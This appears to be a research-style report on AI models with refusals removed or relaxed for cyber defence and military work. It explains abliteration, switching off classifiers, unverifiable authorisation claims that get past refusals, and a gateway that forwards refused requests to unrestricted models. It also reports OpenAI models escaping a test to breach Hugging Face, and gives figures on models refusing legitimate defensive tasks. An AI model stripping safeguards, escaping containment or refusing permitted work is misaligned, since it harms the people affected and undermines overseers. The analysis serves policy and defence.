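# AI models without refusals in cyber defence and national security: how organisations justify, contain and audit them

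## What a model without refusals is, and what security teams do with it

Chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude refuse some requests. For example, they will usually decline to write a computer virus. A model first learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing, a stage known as pretraining. Its developer then trains it to refuse, using examples of requests it should decline. Refusals hinder people who mean harm, but they also hinder people whose job is to attack computers with the owner's permission, take live malware apart or answer soldiers' questions about weapons, because their requests often read like a criminal's. Some security teams and military suppliers therefore look for models that refuse little or nothing.

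### What can stop a harmful answer

A trained refusal is part of the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. Other safeguards are outside the model. One is a classifier, a separate filter that whoever hosts the model runs on incoming requests or outgoing answers. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, launched its Fable 5 model in June 2026 with classifiers to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or copying the model's abilities into a rival. Requests that trigger a classifier go to an older, weaker model, and the user is told of the switch. Hosts also forbid certain uses in a usage policy and enforce it by banning accounts.

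It can be hard for a user to tell whether a request was blocked by the model itself or by a filter around it. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) put military questions to 31 public models and received a fair number of blank replies from some of the hosted ones. They counted these separately from refusals because they presumed that a filter had produced them and that a filter is much easier to change than the model's own behaviour. The US government's testing body for AI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), makes the same distinction between "model-level" and "system-level" safeguards. For the capability tests in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI ran the American models with their system-level safeguards off and their trained refusals still in place.

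The distinction matters most when a developer publishes the weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and alter it. The trained refusals are part of the weights, so they come with the download. Classifiers may come with it too, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a user who holds the model can trivially switch them off. The developer cannot see what people ask, and cannot ban them because they have no accounts. The usage policy can still apply as a licence term. Google's terms for its open-weight model Gemma 3, for example, forbid circumventing safety filters, but Google cannot easily detect a breach on a private server.

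The developer also cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot withdraw gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because it is an open-weight model, downloaded more than three million times a month.

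Trained refusals are therefore the only technical safeguard that reliably comes with a downloaded model, and the person who downloads the model can edit them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that both open and closed models can have safeguards, but those of open models are much easier to remove.

### Three things that go by the name "uncensored"

Some ordinary open-weight models don't refuse much of the work that security teams do. GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026, is the best-documented case. In CAISI's tests, it refused most of 30 requests with a plainly malicious purpose but none of 10 tasks in exploit development (writing code that takes advantage of a software flaw). Nobody had tampered with the model. Its refusals seem to respond to stated bad intent, which a technical task need not include. In July 2026 the model-sharing site Hugging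 Face suffered an intrusion, and its staff found that hosted models blocked their attempts to analyse the attacker's commands. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they ran GLM-5.2 on their own infrastructure instead.

A refusal-removed model is an open-weight model that someone, usually not its developer, has altered so that it rarely or never refuses requests. It will generally answer openly malicious requests as well as technical ones. Thousands are free to download, and sellers and hobbyists advertise them as "uncensored". That name is a slight exaggeration, since the refusal-removed military model that FitzGerald and colleagues made still declined a substantial share of their hardest questions.

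The developer of a reduced-refusal model loosens the restrictions itself, for customers it has chosen, and usually keeps the weights on its own servers. It therefore controls customers' accounts, can keep records of their use and can cut off access. Developers can lift the classifiers that block requests or train the model to refuse less. Anthropic's Mythos 5 is an example of the first approach, with the same underlying model as Fable 5 but the safeguards off in some areas. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes both approaches. Vetted customers get GPT-5.5 with fewer classifier blocks, and a smaller group gets GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to be more permissive on security tasks. OpenAI says its safeguards still block even vetted customers from stealing credentials, deploying malware and attacking third parties' systems. Anthropic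 keeps all Mythos 5 traffic for 30 days.

Confusing these kinds of model causes practical problems. A company rule against "uncensored" models would ban an altered copy of GLM-5.2 but allow the original, although both will write exploits. A manager who has read that some models never refuse may also expect that of a reduced-refusal model, which still refuses some requests.

### Abliteration, and why it adds no knowledge

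Abliteration is a common way to remove a model's refusals by editing its weights directly, without retraining. It is based on *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). While a model processes a request, its internal state is a long list of numbers, and a consistent pattern in such lists can be described as a direction in a space with many dimensions. Arditi and colleagues found a single direction linked to refusing in each of 13 open chat models. When they erased it, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. Scores on tests of general ability barely changed, apart from a small drop on TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. Other people soon turned the finding into the procedure now called abliteration.

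*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, such as declining on safety grounds and declining because the request is beyond the model's abilities, and finds a different direction for each, which complicates the earlier picture of a single switch. Abliteration can also change behaviour unrelated to refusal. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) had two open models and their abliterated copies make 21,600 predictions about whether Polish shares would rise or fall, a task on which the originals never refused. The abliterated copies predicted a rise more often, by 12 percentage points in one model family and 7 in the other. Their stated confidence fell in one family and rose in the other. The study is by one researcher, covers copies from a single maker and uses a task far from security work, but it gives security teams reason to test the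 altered model itself rather than rely on the original's scores.

Removing a model's refusals gives access to what it already knows but doesn't teach it anything new. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, before anyone trains them to refuse. On ExploitBench, a test of building attacks on the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, GLM-5.2 reached about 21% of the possible marks and Anthropic's Mythos Preview reached 57%. Abliterating GLM-5.2 should do nothing to close that gap, since it wasn't refusing the tasks. Raising its score would require further training. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, practise security tasks in controlled environments. OpenAI, by contrast, did not intend the first GPT-5.5-Cyber to be significantly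 more capable than GPT-5.5.

By the same logic, filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data is one safeguard that still works after a model is downloaded, since it leaves less for anyone to unlock. Casper and colleagues report that this has worked for some knowledge related to biological weapons. They leave open whether it can work for hacking, where the knowledge needed for attack is hard to separate from the knowledge needed for defence.

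A model that never declines can also answer when it lacks the information to do so. One question set that FitzGerald and colleagues used contains many questions that can't be answered because they mention invented terms or don't specify which ship they are about. The abliterated military model answered 76% of that set and almost never responded that it lacked information, so some of its answers were probably made up.

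### The work

Most of the security work is older than language models. In a penetration test, a tester breaks into a system with its owner's consent. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) distinguishes this from a vulnerability assessment, which is mostly automatic and lists weaknesses without exploiting them. A penetration tester has to find a real weakness and exploit it, and a model that refuses requests for attack code is of limited help with exploitation.

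Red-teaming goes further and imitates a particular kind of adversary. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) tries to bring together the word's two meanings. In cybersecurity, a red team plays the attacker against an organisation under written rules of engagement, which set, among other things, the scope (the systems and actions the test covers). In AI, red-teaming usually means trying to make a model misbehave, often without such rules. The two communities have worked separately. In the literature the paper draws on, all 99 papers on AI red teams described an attack on an AI component, but none of the 69 on cyber red teams did. Because real attackers take whichever way in is easiest, this report uses the word in both senses, to mean an authorised attack on one's own or a client's systems, including AI.

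A growing share of those systems are agents, models that use tools to work through many steps by themselves. In CAISI's test, an agent works in a mock office with email, a calendar and documents, and testers plant text in that material to divert the agent to an attacker's task. An organisation that wants to test its own agents this way needs a supply of such text, ideally text that adapts as the agent's defences improve. Writing it by hand is slow, and a model with refusals may well decline to write it because the request resembles an attack.

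Phishing exercises raise the same difficulty with plain English text. The organisation sends its own staff fake phishing messages to see who clicks, so someone has to write convincing ones. Happe and colleagues list phishing text among the things criminals get from models, so a trainer's prompt looks much like a criminal's. Malware analysis means giving the model real attack code to learn what the code does. The log of the intrusion at Hugging Face had more than 17,000 events, and working through it with a model took hours instead of the days the company would have expected.

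Military and intelligence users, by contrast, mainly want answers. FitzGerald and colleagues had US Army veterans write 221 questions that soldiers might realistically ask and that a model might classify as dangerous. They argue that military action is violent by nature and that soldiers must understand terrorist tactics to defend against them. All of the researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds military models, so they have a commercial stake in the conclusion, though the need they describe is plausible. In WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a counterterrorism researcher suggests that law enforcement may also use altered models, to simulate possible attacks.

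### One request through three kinds of model

A company that has just patched a published flaw in its web software can test the patch directly. It builds a copy of the unpatched system in a lab, writes an exploit that works on it, applies the patch and checks whether the exploit now fails. Writing the exploit is the central step, and OpenAI has published its models' answers to a prompt for it. The prompt names a real flaw from December 2025 in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites, and asks for a working exploit with documentation.

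Ordinary GPT-5.5 and the reduced-refusal version for vetted customers respond differently to the same prompt, which mentions neither a lab nor a patch. The ordinary model either flags the conversation as a possible security risk or declines and offers safer help, such as a scanner that looks for affected versions. The reduced-refusal version writes a deliberately vulnerable test server, the exploit and the instructions. OpenAI vetted the customer beforehand, so the evidence of good faith comes from the account rather than the prompt.

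An unaltered GLM-5.2 would very likely help too. CAISI tested it on similar exploit tasks, giving it a flawed build and the patch that fixes it, and asking for the strongest attack it could construct. The model never refused, though its attacks often fell well short. It would probably have declined if the same engineer had described the job as a break-in at a competitor.

An abliterated GLM-5.2 would probably comply under either description. On this task, it gives the honest engineer no advantage and may bring side effects like those Fafuła measured. It has an advantage on requests that sound malicious however they are worded, such as requests for a convincing phishing message or an instruction meant to hijack an agent.

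In the second step of OpenAI's example, the prompt asks the model to try the exploit on a live internet address. GPT-5.5 with trusted access stops there and offers a check limited to systems the organisation owns. GPT-5.5-Cyber builds the tool for attacking live targets. OpenAI gives that model to fewer customers, under stronger verification and monitoring for misuse. On a help page, OpenAI also limits the programme's customers to systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and tells them to keep a separate workspace for this work.

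An organisation that runs a refusal-removed model on its own servers has none of this unless it builds it. Happe and colleagues describe responsibility as shared among the user, the maker of the tool and the maker of the model, and conclude that a user who delegates a job to an agent can never hand over all responsibility for it. Somebody has to decide beforehand who may use the model and on which systems. If a tester types the wrong address, the model will most likely attack it. Network restrictions are the only way to keep that traffic inside the lab, and the organisation needs logs to find out afterwards who sent it.

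## Why defenders and militaries want models that do not refuse

Security teams most often say they take on the burden of a refusal-removed model because refusals lose them time. In *The Safety Penalty* (2026), Cisco Talos, the threat-research group of the network company Cisco, argues that every refusal forces an analyst to do the work by hand, a harmful delay while an intruder is still on the network. Attackers avoid this delay by choosing a model that won't refuse them. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, made a similar complaint to Forlini (2026) in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*: "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission."

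Refusals may do more harm when work is automated. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) points out that a person can rephrase a question after a refusal, whereas an agent may stop partway through a job and leave a system exposed. Military suppliers instead justify models that do not refuse by pointing out that soldiers' ordinary questions are often about violence.

Cisco sells security products and Delangue's business depends on open models, so neither is neutral. People also often conclude too much from the comparison with attackers, because a defender's model only has to do the defender's tasks, even if an attacker's model refuses nothing. The case for removing refusals depends on how often models refuse those tasks and whether anything short of removing refusals would fix the problem.

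### Refusals at a student competition

Campbell and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI, studied 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The organisers had authorised the exercise, so the researchers treated every prompt as legitimate and every refusal as a mistake. Each conversation was a single question and answer with one of three models from 2024. Overall, the models refused 12.2% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of the time, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%.

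The refusal rate varied much more by task. It was 43.8% for system hardening (fixing a system's weak settings), 34.3% for malware analysis, 22.7% for vulnerability assessment, 18.9% for incident response and 0% for log analysis. The hardening figure is surprising because hardening is among the most purely defensive kinds of security work.

Part of the explanation may be how the researchers counted refusals. Their software marked a reply as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a list that included "could be used for" and "potentially dangerous", which a complete and helpful answer about closing a network port could easily contain. When three of the researchers labelled 200 replies by hand, they found refusals in 35% of them, while the software flagged 50%. The same ratio across the whole set would lower the overall rate to about 8.5%. That is a rough guess, because the software flagged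 half the replies in the sample but only an eighth of the whole set, so the sample can't be typical. Campbell and colleagues describe their rates as upper bounds. They also used keywords to sort prompts into tasks, so some prompts are probably in the wrong category.

In the study's best-known finding, models refused 21.8% of prompts in which students said they were authorised, against 11.6% of other prompts. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to associate such claims with attempts to trick them. To check, they had a model rewrite the prompts without the claims, and refusals fell to 13.7%. One student had asked for a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, to train "cyber athletes" for a competition try-out. Llama refused, but it answered a rewritten request for the same tool for "a cybersecurity challenge". The example supports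 the finding, but it also shows that some prompts in this "defensive" set were requests for attack tools.

The finding is based on fairly few prompts. The published averages imply that only about 135 of the 2,390 prompts contained a claim of authorisation. The paper's most striking figure, a 50% refusal rate for prompts that combined such a claim with attack vocabulary, seems to be based on about ten prompts.

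There is also good reason for a model to give little weight to a claim it can't check. IT Brew's *What's the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?* describes a separate Talos study of prompts written by real attackers. Most of the attackers simply told the model that they had permission, without any clever disguise, and it complied. Because models can't verify such claims, they seem to refuse some honest students and help some criminals.

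Rewording doesn't look like a dependable fix either. Models refused 30.5% of prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", against 11.2% of the rest, but the two groups were different prompts on different subjects, so the words may not explain the gap. Campbell and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict refusals. One that used a numerical summary of each prompt's overall meaning scored 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while one that used only attack words and authorisation claims scored 0.57. The models apparently refused prompts that broadly resembled harmful requests, and a defender can't remove that resemblance by picking different words.

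### Refusals by 2026 models

All three of those models are now old. The closest thing to an update is *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), in which Kassianik, Nelson and Singer tested agents on both attack and defence. The attacking tasks were 39 hacking puzzles from the Cybench benchmark. The defending tasks were 31 questions about break-ins at a fictional company, which the agents had to answer by searching the company's logs. Each agent attempted every task three times, for a total of 117 attacking runs and 93 defending runs.

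| Model | Attacking runs refused (of 117) | Attacking score | Defending runs with a refusal (of 93) | Defending score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 117 | 0% | 5 | 88.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 106 | 9.4% | 0 | 91.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 39 | 65.8% | 0 | 92.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 10 | 79.5% | 0 | 83.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 94.1% | 0 | 81.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 76.2% | 2 | 93.9% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash (open-weight) | 0 | 86.4% | 0 | 73.0% |

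Models range from refusing none of the attacking tasks to refusing all of them, but they rarely refuse to investigate logs. GPT-5.5, a hosted model that refused only 7 runs, scored highest on the attacking tasks. DeepSeek v4 Flash, an unaltered open-weight model, came second and refused none.

Sol's attacking score was low largely because of the account the researchers were using. After the account passed the first tier of OpenAI's identity checks, the score rose from 9.4% to 87.2%. Kassianik and colleagues don't attribute the rise to the checks alone, because the later runs took place on a different date and OpenAI may have changed its systems in between. Over the same period, Sol's defending score fell from 91.4% to 78.8%, which identity checks wouldn't obviously cause. Still, the checks probably account for most of the 78-point rise in the attacking score, since refusals had been holding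 it down.

Safeguards can block security work even when the developer has vetted the user. In *Choose Your Fighter* (2026), Cisco Talos had models examine about 80,000 log records and judge whether they were real or synthetic, a task that uses many of the same skills as investigating an incident. Safeguards blocked Fable in 21 of 31 attempts, even though the account was in Anthropic's programme for verified security professionals, and Talos dropped the model from the main experiment. Claude Sonnet 5 had no refusals or blocks at low or medium reasoning effort but ten across the three highest settings. GPT-5.6 Sol completed every round at every setting, so a security team blocked by one developer's model could have switched to another's.

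Models now rarely refuse ordinary questions outright. In *Same Request, Different Boundary*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) put 150 real questions from a security forum to eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Nearly all the benign questions got full answers. Of 400 replies to ambiguous questions, where the purpose or permission was unclear, 301 (75.3%) were full answers. Another 76 gave useful but deliberately limited help, the provider blocked 14, and the model refused 9. Counting only refusals would miss most of the cases in which help was held back.

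These results make the 12.2% figure a poor guide to current models. It is too high for routine questions and far too low for hacking tasks sent from an unverified account to some of the most capable hosted models.

Safeguards can also block harmless tests while allowing attacks on real websites. Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026), in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, built dummy websites with deliberate flaws and asked eight agents to attack them. When a dummy site appeared under the web address of a real organisation, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every time, although it was only a harmless copy on the tester's own machine. In a harder version, the researchers inserted flawed pages into real production websites in fields such as healthcare and government, and six of the eight agents refused 5% of the time or less. Agents checked what the target was and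 then refused, as the researchers wanted, in only 18 of 800 runs. An engineer testing a realistic copy of the company's website would face the same unnecessary refusals. Removing refusals would solve that problem, but it would also mean that agents never refused to attack real websites.

### What refusals do to a ten-step task

An agent's job consists of many steps, so even a modest refusal rate could add up. If each of ten steps had a 12.2% chance of a refusal, the chance of getting through all ten without one would be about 27% (0.878^10). At the rough corrected rate of 8.5%, it would be about 41%.

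That calculation assumes that a refusal at one step has no bearing on the others, which is probably wrong. Campbell and colleagues found that refusals cluster. Among the ten prompts closest in meaning to a refused prompt, 32.7% had also been refused, compared with 12.3% for other prompts. The steps of one investigation tend to concern the same malware or the same server, so refusals would be concentrated in some investigations. If half of all tasks had no refusals and the other half had them at 24.4% of their steps, the average refusal rate would still be 12.2%, but about 53% of tasks would finish without one. If every task had refusals at either all of its steps or none, the figure would be 88%.

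Earlier exchanges in a conversation also affect whether a model answers fully. Yang and colleagues put invented exchanges in front of their ambiguous questions. Full answers fell from 75.3% to 57.8% when the model appeared to have already refused the question twice, and rose to 81.0% when it appeared to have answered it twice. A smaller repeat of the experiment reproduced the fall but not the rise. An agent may therefore be less likely to recover from a refusal if it continues in the same conversation. Full answers also fell, from 74.2% to 57.2%, even when the invented conversation had moved smoothly through a task in stages, from explanation to a limited demonstration, before asking for another version.

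The type of step probably matters most. Campbell and colleagues imagine an agent that detects an intrusion, analyses the malware and hardens the system. Their refusal rates for log analysis, malware analysis and hardening, again assuming independence, imply that only 37% of these three-step tasks would finish without a refusal. At the same rates, a task made up entirely of log analysis would always finish without one.

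The log investigations that Kassianik and colleagues ran measure this more directly. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 15 tool calls per investigation and met no refusals in any of the 93. If each call had carried a 12.2% risk of refusal, only about one investigation in seven would have finished without one. A refusal also doesn't have to end the job. Talos had its software retry blocked attempts, and an agent can also start a new conversation or pass the step to another model. The 27% figure usefully illustrates how errors compound, but it shouldn't be used as a forecast in a business case.

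### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face had to investigate an intrusion that OpenAI later disclosed was carried out by OpenAI's own models, which had escaped from a test. To reconstruct the attack, Hugging Face needed to give a model large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code, but the hosted models' safeguards blocked them. Hugging Face didn't name the hosted models at first, but Fortune (2026) reports that the company later identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and wrote that they "refused a large part of that work".

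This fits what Talos found with Fable, but looks worse than the 5 refusals in 93 that Kassianik and colleagues recorded. The material may explain the difference. Their agents searched a well-known public training dataset a few records at a time, whereas Hugging Face was submitting live attack code in bulk. An organisation that wants to know how its hosted model would behave in an emergency should therefore test it on the kind of material an emergency would produce.

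*The Safety Penalty* calls GLM-5.2, the model used in the incident, "unconstrained", but it was the unaltered version with its refusals intact. The incident is good evidence for keeping a capable open-weight model ready, but no evidence that anyone needed to remove a model's refusals.

Hugging Face also had a reason unrelated to refusals for running GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Doing so kept the attacker's data and the working credentials in the log from leaving the company. In its disclosure, the company recommends that other defenders choose and check such a model before an incident, and adds that this is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Some readers still used the disclosure to argue against such measures. Forlini quotes David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, who wrote that "the guardrails actually impaired defensive security" and that there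 was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones handle.

Most organisations would find the switch harder than Hugging Face did, because its business is hosting open models and it had the hardware and staff to run a large one at short notice. A team that replaces its hosted model entirely to avoid a few refusals may also get worse analysis in its daily work. On the log investigations, GLM-5.2 scored 68.2% against 93.9% for Claude Opus 4.8. Some of that gap may come from Opus remembering the data rather than analysing it better, because the dataset is old and public and Opus could answer half the questions without seeing any logs.

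That is a reason to have a fallback model. In a post for the training company SANS, Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a study of the breach, advises testing an open-weight model in advance: "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." In *When Frontier Models Say No*, DeGrazia lists privacy, cost, and freedom from rate limits and content restrictions among the reasons to run models locally. She teaches a course on the subject but advises against using only local models.

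It isn't clear whether vetted access would have prevented the refusals Hugging Face encountered. OpenAI brought the company into its trusted access programme afterwards, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, but the models that had refused were Anthropic's, and Talos had trouble with Fable even on a verified account.

### Soldiers' questions

The strongest evidence for removing refusals is military. FitzGerald and colleagues tested 31 public models on 221 questions. DeepSeek R1 answered the most, at 66.7%, while Claude 4.5 Opus answered 39.2%, GPT-5.2 answered 4.2% and GPT-5 Nano answered 1.5%. These rates are much lower than any in the studies of routine security questions.

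These results don't describe typical use, because the veterans chose questions that a model was likely to refuse. The scoring also ignored whether answers were correct. Software first looked for phrases such as "I can't", and a second model then judged whether the reply was a refusal, a deflection or an admission of ignorance. This is more careful than searching for phrases alone, and three different judge models agreed with one another at least 98.6% of the time. The researchers had not yet checked the judges against human labels.

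The researchers also tested three models from their own company, EdgeRunner AI. One of them, EdgeRunner 20B, answered 3.0% of the questions. After abliteration, it answered 69.5%, refused 29.0% and deflected the rest. Scores on the company's other military tests, which cover subjects such as combat medicine and logistics, fell by an average of 2% in relative terms, so a score of 80 would drop to about 78.4.

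Going further was expensive. The researchers produced a series of versions with progressively heavier edits, and the cost rose steeply.

| Share of the 221 questions answered | Average relative change on other military tests |
|---|---|
| 3.0% (unaltered) | none |
| 69.5% | −2.0% |
| 79.6% | −4.8% |
| 88.2% | −7.1% |
| 93.1% | −14.3% |
| 82.7% (heaviest edit) | −34.2% |

With the heaviest edits, the model answered fewer questions and did worse at everything else. Scores also fell much more in some subjects than in others. In the version that answered 93.1% of questions, they fell by 28% on a personnel test and by 24% on one about the C-130 transport aircraft, but by only 4% on a cyber test. The researchers read through the new mistakes and found no clear pattern. The model's reasoning was as long as before but wrong more often. An army that used such a model would have to retest it on every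 subject it cared about.

The jump from 3.0% to 69.5% also partly reflects the starting point. EdgeRunner 20B derives from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, one of the strictest models in the test, which also answered 3.0%. The company's EdgeRunner Medium, which derives from a model by the French company Mistral, answered 63.7% without abliteration. Choosing a more permissive base model and training it for military work therefore came within six points of the abliterated model. Even some ordinary American models answered about half, with Llama 4 Scout at 54.3% and Gemma 3 27B at 48.4%.

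FitzGerald and colleagues call abliteration a "stopgap". They would prefer to build a military model whose later training never includes examples of refusing military questions, so that there is nothing to remove afterwards. This is the most expensive option, and their employer is in business to provide it, but their own table does support the claim that heavy abliteration does real damage. They have not yet demonstrated such a model. EdgeRunner Medium, the closest to it in the paper, still refused a third of the questions.

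Militaries would remove only the refusals that stop soldiers doing their jobs and keep the others, such as refusals to help with harassment or disclose personal information. Abliteration is a blunt way to do this because it targets refusal in general.

### Which tasks need refusal removal

Removing refusals is necessary for a task only if no unaltered model available to the organisation will do the work and the altered model does it well enough to be worth using. A refusal by one hosted model does not establish either condition. The table applies this test to the work described so far and lists the least drastic remedy that seems likely to succeed for each task.

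| Task | Remedy to try first | Is removal necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| System hardening, vulnerability assessment | An ordinary hosted model, ideally with better-calibrated refusals | No |
| Log analysis during an incident | A second hosted model, or an unaltered open-weight model run locally | No |
| Malware analysis | Vetted access, or an unaltered open-weight model | Probably not |
| Exploit development, penetration testing | Vetted access, or an unaltered open-weight model | Rarely |
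| Phishing exercises, text for attacking one's own agents | Vetted access, or a person who writes the text | Sometimes |
| Military questions about weapons and terrorism | A permissive base model with military training | Sometimes, as a stopgap |

Several unaltered open-weight models did well on the hacking puzzles, even though exploit development sounds like the most dangerous work on the list. Kimi K3 solved 86.3% of the puzzles and GLM-5.2 solved 73.5%. A team that wants an abliterated model to write exploits should first try the original.

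The case is stronger for phishing messages and text meant to hijack an agent, since even a permissive model or a vetted programme may refuse such requests. None of the studies above measured refusals on this kind of work, so an organisation would have to measure them itself. Refusals also matter more when more messages are needed. An employee can write the handful needed for a yearly phishing exercise in an afternoon, but continuous testing of an agent may need thousands of attacks, and a model that often refuses is a serious obstacle to that.

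Better-calibrated refusals would reduce the problem for everyone, but for hosted models the calibration is up to the developers. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that they weigh what an answer would contribute to an attack, and how much harm could follow, against its value to defenders and how often legitimate users ask for it. The technical complexity of the request affects both sides of that comparison. Developers then don't have to rely on what users say about themselves, which they can't verify. Jones and colleagues propose that an agent inspect the target before deciding whether to refuse, which should help when dummy sites use real addresses. They concede that an agent still can't reliably confirm that the owner has given permission, so it will still be unable to tell some legitimate tests from crimes.

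In the meantime, a security team can choose where its model runs. Talos describes an option between owning the hardware and accepting a developer's safeguards, in which a cloud company runs a model the customer chooses and adds no filters of its own. It also suggests a gateway that sends ordinary work to a hosted model and automatically passes anything that model refuses to an unrestricted one. This would save the time lost to refusals, but it would also override every correct refusal, including those of requests from a dishonest employee or a hijacked agent. Passing refused requests to an unaltered open-weight model would be safer, since it would still decline some of these. Alternatively, a person could review each refused request before the gateway passes it on.

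Talos's simplest recommendation is to record how often models refuse. For this test, the record should cover the organisation's own tasks and note which unaltered alternatives also refused. The organisation will need to repeat the measurements, because a new model version or a change in account status can change the results substantially, as happened with GPT-5.6 Sol within a few weeks.

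## Reduced-refusal models supplied by their developers

Vetted access is one of the first remedies to try when a model refuses malware analysis or exploit work. The developer relaxes its own model's refusals for customers it has checked, and can still revoke their access. OpenAI and Anthropic run the best-documented schemes. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that Google's Fairwind Program now also gives vetted defenders the Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber guardrails. Governments negotiate their own access arrangements.

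### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, alongside a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that a request such as "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from someone fixing the code or from someone planning to attack it, so OpenAI decided to check who was asking. Individuals who proved their identity met fewer blocks, and teams that wanted a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only programme. Approved users still had to follow OpenAI's usage policies, and the company said it would continue to prevent data theft, malware creation and unauthorised testing.

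In April, OpenAI added higher tiers to its trusted access programme and offered customers in the top ones GPT-5.4-Cyber. OpenAI had trained this model to refuse less security work and to reverse-engineer compiled software without its source code, a common task in malware analysis. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes plans to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams to the programme, though the new model went first to a smaller group of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. US government agencies couldn't get it at launch, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*.

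GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May, for defenders of critical infrastructure. A June update made the model slightly more capable as well as more permissive. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* reports that it scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software flaws, compared with 81.8% for GPT-5.5.

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that by August many defenders still faced high refusal rates from the leading models. OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue lifts the classifiers around general-purpose models for defensive work. Red adds models that OpenAI trained to refuse less, beginning with GPT-5.5-Cyber and the new GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares how often each answers requests for advanced attack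 work, such as chaining several exploits together or bypassing a login.

| Model and access | Requests answered |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary account | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Lifting the classifiers made almost no difference here because GPT-5.6 Sol's trained refusals remained. Blue may still be useful, since OpenAI chose requests that Blue isn't meant to cover, and the same model did far better on Kassianik and colleagues' hacking puzzles once their account had passed a first identity check. A team considering Blue should find out whether classifiers or trained refusals are blocking its work.

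The most permissive model is not always the best. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes to the Cyber model's shorter, less detailed reports.

GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November 2026, refuses less and is much more skilled at hacking. In OpenAI's research, it produced working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many servers run, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that OpenAI rates the model's hacking ability at the top level of its risk scale, one above GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI has therefore released it first to a select group of Red customers. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* adds that the company trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set, which matters more when a model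 refuses less.

OpenAI has also changed what it blocks. In May, it still ruled out credential theft. In August, it published an example in which GPT-5.6-Cyber agreed to write a Mac tool that gets past the prompts protecting stored passwords and decrypts the Chrome browser's cookies, which can keep a person logged in to websites. GPT-5.5-Cyber had refused the same request. Such a tool could be used for an authorised red-team test or for theft. The current rules depend more on permission than on technique. OpenAI bans dual-use work that has malicious intent, lacks authorisation or goes beyond it. Some requests still trigger a refusal or a classifier, even in Red.

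### How a customer gets in

Individuals can apply only for Blue. OpenAI requires applicants to be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan, pass an identity check and turn on stricter account security, including a physical security key. A passkey saved on a phone doesn't count. The security rules protect against criminals using a stolen account to access the reduced-refusal model.

For a company, OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* sets out a longer process:

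1. The company submits an intake form.
2. Persona, an identity-checking firm, asks the company's contact to verify the business.
3. OpenAI runs its own checks and decides which tier the company may use.
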